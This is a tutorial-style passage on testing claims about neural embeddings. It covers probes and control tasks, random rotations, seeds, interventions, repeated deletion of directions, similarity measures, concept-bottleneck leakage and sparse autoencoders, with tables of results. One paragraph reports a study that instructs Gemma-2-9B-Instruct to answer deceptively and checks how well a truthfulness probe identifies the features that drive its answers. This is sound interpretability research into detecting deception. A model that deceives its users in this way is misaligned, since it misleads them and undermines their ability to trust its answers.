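|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well. But the 1,000-unit probe does almost as well on a meaningless task, so its accuracy reveals much less about the vectors.

A control task for reviews needs something that repeats, and sentences rarely do, but one could give each film a random label and train a probe to predict it from the film's reviews. One could also shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether patching a hidden state into a model will succeed. Success depends partly on how early in the chain of reasoning the state occurs, so a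 probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher than the control probes, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For reviews, one could shuffle sentiment labels within each product category, in case the probe has only learned that kitchen goods get better reviews than phones.

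A threshold on a single axis has too few adjustable numbers to memorise much. The greater risk is that a search over many axes will find one that matches the labels by chance. If 4,096 axes were pure noise, the best of them would still have a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the labels of 100 reviews, or about 0.04 with those of 10,000 reviews. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search shows how strong a correlation chance alone can produce.

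One weakness of control tasks is that accuracy on them depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, possibly because words are easier to identify from the first layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on the control task, although other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain anything relevant to random labels.

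### Rotated axes, untrained networks and second seeds

Next, the engineer compares the axis with randomly rotated axes, repeating the search for the best axis after each rotation. If a rotated axis does nearly as well, the engineer has found information about sentiment but no reason to single out the original axis.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, made a related comparison for the sentiment unit. They drew 100 units at random from the 4,096, trained a classifier on them and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Comparing 100 units with one is hardly even-handed, but the result shows that information about sentiment is spread widely over the embedding. They also trained classifiers with and without the unit:

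| Units available to the classifier | Treebank sentences (%) | IMDB reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 91.46 |

The unit alone does almost as well as the whole embedding, but so does the embedding without the unit. The conclusion that nearly all the information was in one number was therefore wrong. One axis can be highly accurate even when the others also contain the information.

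Comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much of the accuracy depends on training, since even random weights preserve information about telltale words like "wonderful" and "terrible". If the untrained network scores 84% and the trained one 92%, training accounts for only 8 points.

Retraining from a different random seed shows whether the axis is a one-off. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model and again found a single unit that strongly predicted sentiment, so this kind of training seems to produce one fairly reliably. But high values now meant unfavourable reviews, the reverse of the original, as in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia. Comparisons between seeds therefore have to allow for units changing sign as well as order.

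### Changing the axis and watching the output

None of these checks shows that the network uses the axis. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated text. The network generated mostly favourable reviews at one setting and mostly unfavourable ones at the other. The unit therefore affects the generated text, even though a classifier can work without it.

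Setting an axis to an extreme or unusual value can produce effects that never occur in normal operation. A safer intervention is to copy the axis's value from a real favourable review into the processing of an unfavourable one and check whether the output changes as predicted. Repeating the swap along random directions shows how much change to expect from any disturbance.

The output to watch depends on how people use the embedding, because an axis that affects a language model's next word may not affect a search engine's ranking.

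In more recent models, the feature to change may be a direction rather than a single axis. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the information about sentiment across a range of tasks, and that changing it affects the models' outputs.

Even a successful intervention doesn't settle what the axis should be called. Favourable reviews also tend to recommend a purchase, so the axis might track recommendations instead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a feature may match one label on one set of contrasting examples and a different label on another. The remedy is to find or write texts that fit only one of the candidate meanings, such as an enthusiastic review of a discontinued product.

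Donnelly and Roegiest tested the whole embedding by editing texts. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank sentence reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. A single added word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten positive words reduced accuracy to 50.30%. The edits barely affected embeddings that averaged the activations over the whole text. The final activations evidently depend heavily on how a text ends, so "sentiment of the last few words" would describe them more accurately than "sentiment of the review".

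### Why a readable property may go unused

Part of a representation can have no effect on the readout's output, as with the extra coordinate that Sevetlidis appended. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) note in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* that this is normal, because most networks have fewer outputs than last-layer axes. The loss has no gradient along the directions that don't affect the output, but activations there still change during training because they depend on the same earlier weights as the rest of the representation. They can therefore contain information that a probe can read.

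A property may also remain in an embedding from an earlier stage of training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, because it never varied. Probes still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes of networks trained on mixed tenses were about as accurate. Much of the tense information came from the word embeddings the networks started with. In a separate comparison, starting one simple network from random word embeddings instead reduced probe accuracy from 84% to 60%, still above chance.

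Sometimes the network uses the property, but the probe has found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in linear regression. If activations along different directions are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each direction is

covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + penalty)

The probe's penalty discourages large weights, and many researchers set it to zero. Suppose a direction that the network uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target. With no penalty, its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. An unused direction might have a variance of only 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001 with the target. Its weight is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused direction. With a penalty of 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001.

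They tested this on Llama-2-7B by using a probe to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from the model's activations. They then replaced the activation along the probe's direction with its value for another person. If the model used that direction for birth years, its answer should have moved to the other person's decade. The table compares probes with a penalty, probes without one, and a direction trained specifically to make such interventions work.

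| Direction | Squared error in predicting the birth year | Squared error in decades after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 13.7 |
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Intervening along the direction of the probe that fitted the data best, which had no penalty, had no useful effect on the model's answers. Testing that probe on new people would have raised suspicion, because its error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the probe with a penalty. In a small transformer, however, the probe without a penalty also predicted new data much better, and swaps along its direction still had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work, although they tested only one large model. If changing the engineer's sentiment direction has no effect,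 the model may still use sentiment along another direction.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

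The features were selected for their influence on the answer, so their effect on it is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that the probe's weights alone mostly identified other features. The shared features didn't make the model honest. In one test, removing them changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only four from "false" to "true".

### Deleting a direction may leave the information in place

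Researchers often delete a probe's direction from an embedding to test whether the model depends on the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose an embedding stores sentiment s twice, as (s, s), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, s), from which a newly trained probe can read sentiment equally well. The model fails if later layers use the first coordinate, even though the embedding still contains sentiment. If they use the second, the deletion has no effect, although the model may depend completely on sentiment.

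The simplest safeguard is to train a new probe after the deletion. Jiang did this for small models that had learned tasks such as tracking whether the digits so far contained an odd number of 1s. In one model, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after.

A stronger test deletes one direction, trains a new probe, deletes that probe's direction, and repeats until no linear probe works. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy. Deleting up to 100 of the 128 dimensions this way removed 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine out of ten cases. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%. In many cases a probe could still recover some of the information after the repeated deletions, so deleting all of it might have reduced accuracy further.

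In one run, however, the model still solved the task after 23 deletions, even though linear probes did no better than chance. It may have stored the information in a nonlinear form, which these probes can't detect.

### When to trust distances

The engineer may care less about single axes than about which reviews are similar. The safest measure of similarity is the one that the loss function used, such as cosine if training compared vectors by cosine. Cosines can be arbitrary if training used inner products, as the recommender example showed.

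The meaning of a similarity also depends on which pairs the loss compared. Suppose a search model computes inner products between a query and several documents and turns them into probabilities with softmax. For a query at (2, 1) and documents at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 2 and 1. Adding (3, 3) to both documents moves them to (4, 3) and (3, 4) and raises the scores to 11 and 10. The difference is still 1, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the cosine between the two documents rises from 0 to 0.96.

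In such a model, the ranking of documents for a query is much more trustworthy than the similarity between two documents, which the loss never measured. The example also shows why a rule such as "a cosine above 0.8 means similar" doesn't carry over from one model to another. A better test is whether two texts are more similar than most pairs in the same collection.

Coordinates from different models, or from two versions of the same model, are not directly comparable. With the reversed sentiment unit, for example, a review with a high value in one version would have a low value in the other. To compare two versions, one can embed the same texts with both and fit a rotation or linear map from the old vectors to the new ones. The map has to be tested on texts left out of the fit, because with 768 axes and 768 training texts, a linear map can generally fit the training texts perfectly, even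 if the new vectors are randomly reassigned among them. A good map should place a left-out text's old vector close to its new one. If the map fits poorly, it is safer to embed the whole collection again with the new model.

### Directions defined by words and ratings

The engineer can define a sentiment direction from seed words, as linguists do for danger, instead of searching for a sentiment axis. The usual method is to take pairs of opposites, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", subtract the second word's vector from the first's in each pair, and average the differences. The engineer can then rotate the embedding so that this direction becomes the first axis.

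Directions made from word pairs can be inaccurate. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) found that a size direction made this way greatly overestimated the size of ants and bees. They tried to improve such directions with people's ratings of properties such as the danger of animals or the cost of clothing. They measured success by the proportion of word pairs that a direction put in the right order, which would be about 0.5 by chance.

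| Information used | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Ratings | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Directions fitted to ratings alone did little better than guessing. Most categories had about 50 rated words, while GloVe vectors have 300 axes, so many different directions fit the ratings perfectly. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by scrambling the ratings. They still found a direction that fitted perfectly every time.

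To narrow the choice of direction, the combined method adds the seed words to the training data with extreme ratings and penalises directions far from the one given by the word pairs. The improvement was 27.3 percentage points for the fifth of properties where word pairs had done worst, and 1.7 points for the fifth where they had done best. For formality and complexity, where word pairs already worked well, the ratings mostly didn't help.

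The scores may slightly overstate the combined method's performance because they include comparisons between new words and training words, and the method had already fitted the training words to their ratings.

A direction defined in this way has a clear meaning to the person who defined it, but the network may not use it. Testing whether it does requires the same interventions as before.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

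A concept bottleneck model is trained to give each axis of one layer a chosen meaning. People label the training texts for several concepts, such as whether a review is favourable, mentions the price or mentions delivery. The layer has one axis for each concept, and the loss penalises any difference between the value on that axis and its label. The later layers receive only these values. Rotating the axes would make the values differ from their labels, so here the loss does determine what each axis should track. A person can also correct a value, for instance by raising "favourable" from 0.2 to 1 when the model has missed a joke, and see how the final answer changes.

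But an axis can match its label perfectly and still carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the "favourable" axis has these values:

| Review | Film | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Unfavourable | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The axis represents both sentiment and whether the subject is a film or a book. Rounding each value gives the right sentiment label every time, while values near 0 or 1 indicate a film and less extreme values indicate a book. Later layers can use this difference, although no axis has a label for it.

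Training can encourage leakage when the labelled concepts leave out something the task requires. Suppose the model must also send each review to the film or book department, and both are equally common. Without information about the department, it can only guess, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69. With the values in the table, the later layers could bring this loss close to zero. The less confident values for books raise the loss on the sentiment labels by only 0.05 on average. If the model trains on both losses together, leakage lowers the total unless the sentiment loss is weighted more than 14 times as much as the department loss.

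Training the concept axes first and then freezing them removes this incentive, but some leakage may remain because book reviews may be harder for the model to classify. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before passing it on eliminates the leak in this example, but also discards uncertainty about mixed reviews. To detect leakage, one can test whether a probe can predict other properties from the axis among reviews with the same sentiment label. If it can, changing the axis value may alter the output for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

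### What sparse autoencoders add

Word pairs, ratings and concept labels all require someone to choose the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders can suggest properties that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder applied to the review embedding might find separate directions for praise of the acting, complaints about late delivery and sarcasm. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) uses this kind of method on three sentence-embedding models to look for features in the vectors of individual tokens and check which remain when the model combines those vectors into one sentence vector.

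The directions a sparse autoencoder finds in an embedding also depend heavily on the autoencoder's settings and random starting weights, according to several studies that Korznikov and colleagues cite, including one by Paulo and Belrose (2025). If two runs on the same embeddings give different directions, we can't conclude that either run found the embedding's one true list of features. A direction that recurs across several runs is a better candidate for a real feature, but it may still be incomplete or misnamed. Rare features may not recur, because the autoencoders tend to miss them.

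The size of the dictionary (the number of directions available) also affects which features appear. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the dictionary is unlimited and only one direction is active at a time. An autoencoder could then reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, but this would explain nothing. We therefore can't use the number of directions to count the concepts in an embedding.

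A larger dictionary may also divide a general concept in unexpected ways. Every pig is a mammal, so separate directions for "pig" and "mammal" would both have to be active for a pig. Because training favours few active directions, the autoencoder may instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pig". Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. Their example is a direction for words starting with S that is active for 95% of them but not for an arbitrary 5%. A "favourable" direction might likewise be inactive for reviews that praise the acting because a more specific direction is active instead. An engineer who used the general direction to count favourable reviews would miss those reviews.

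For a property known in advance, such as sentiment, a probe or a direction made from word pairs is simpler to build and test than a sparse autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several of their benchmark tasks. Any direction from an autoencoder still needs the checks for rotation, training, seed and use.

### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence needed |
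|---|---|
| The embedding contains information about sentiment | A probe that works on new texts and does much worse on a control task |
| Training made sentiment easier to read | Higher probe accuracy than in an untrained network with the same architecture |
| This particular axis is special | A better match than the best axis after random rotations |
| This kind of training reliably produces such an axis | A matching axis in networks trained from other seeds, allowing for changes of order and sign |
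| The model uses this direction | A predictable change in output after swapping in values from real texts, and little change for random directions |
| The model needs the information | A large loss of accuracy once newly trained probes can no longer find it, and a small loss after deleting as many random directions |
| The axis tracks sentiment and not something related to it | Texts in which the two come apart |
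| Two texts are similar | A high score on the measure used in training, compared with other pairs in the collection |
| Two models represent a text in the same way | A map fitted on some texts and tested on others |
| A labelled axis carries only its label | Failure to predict other properties from it among texts with the same label |
| A sparse autoencoder has found a stable feature | Similar directions from other seeds and dictionary sizes |
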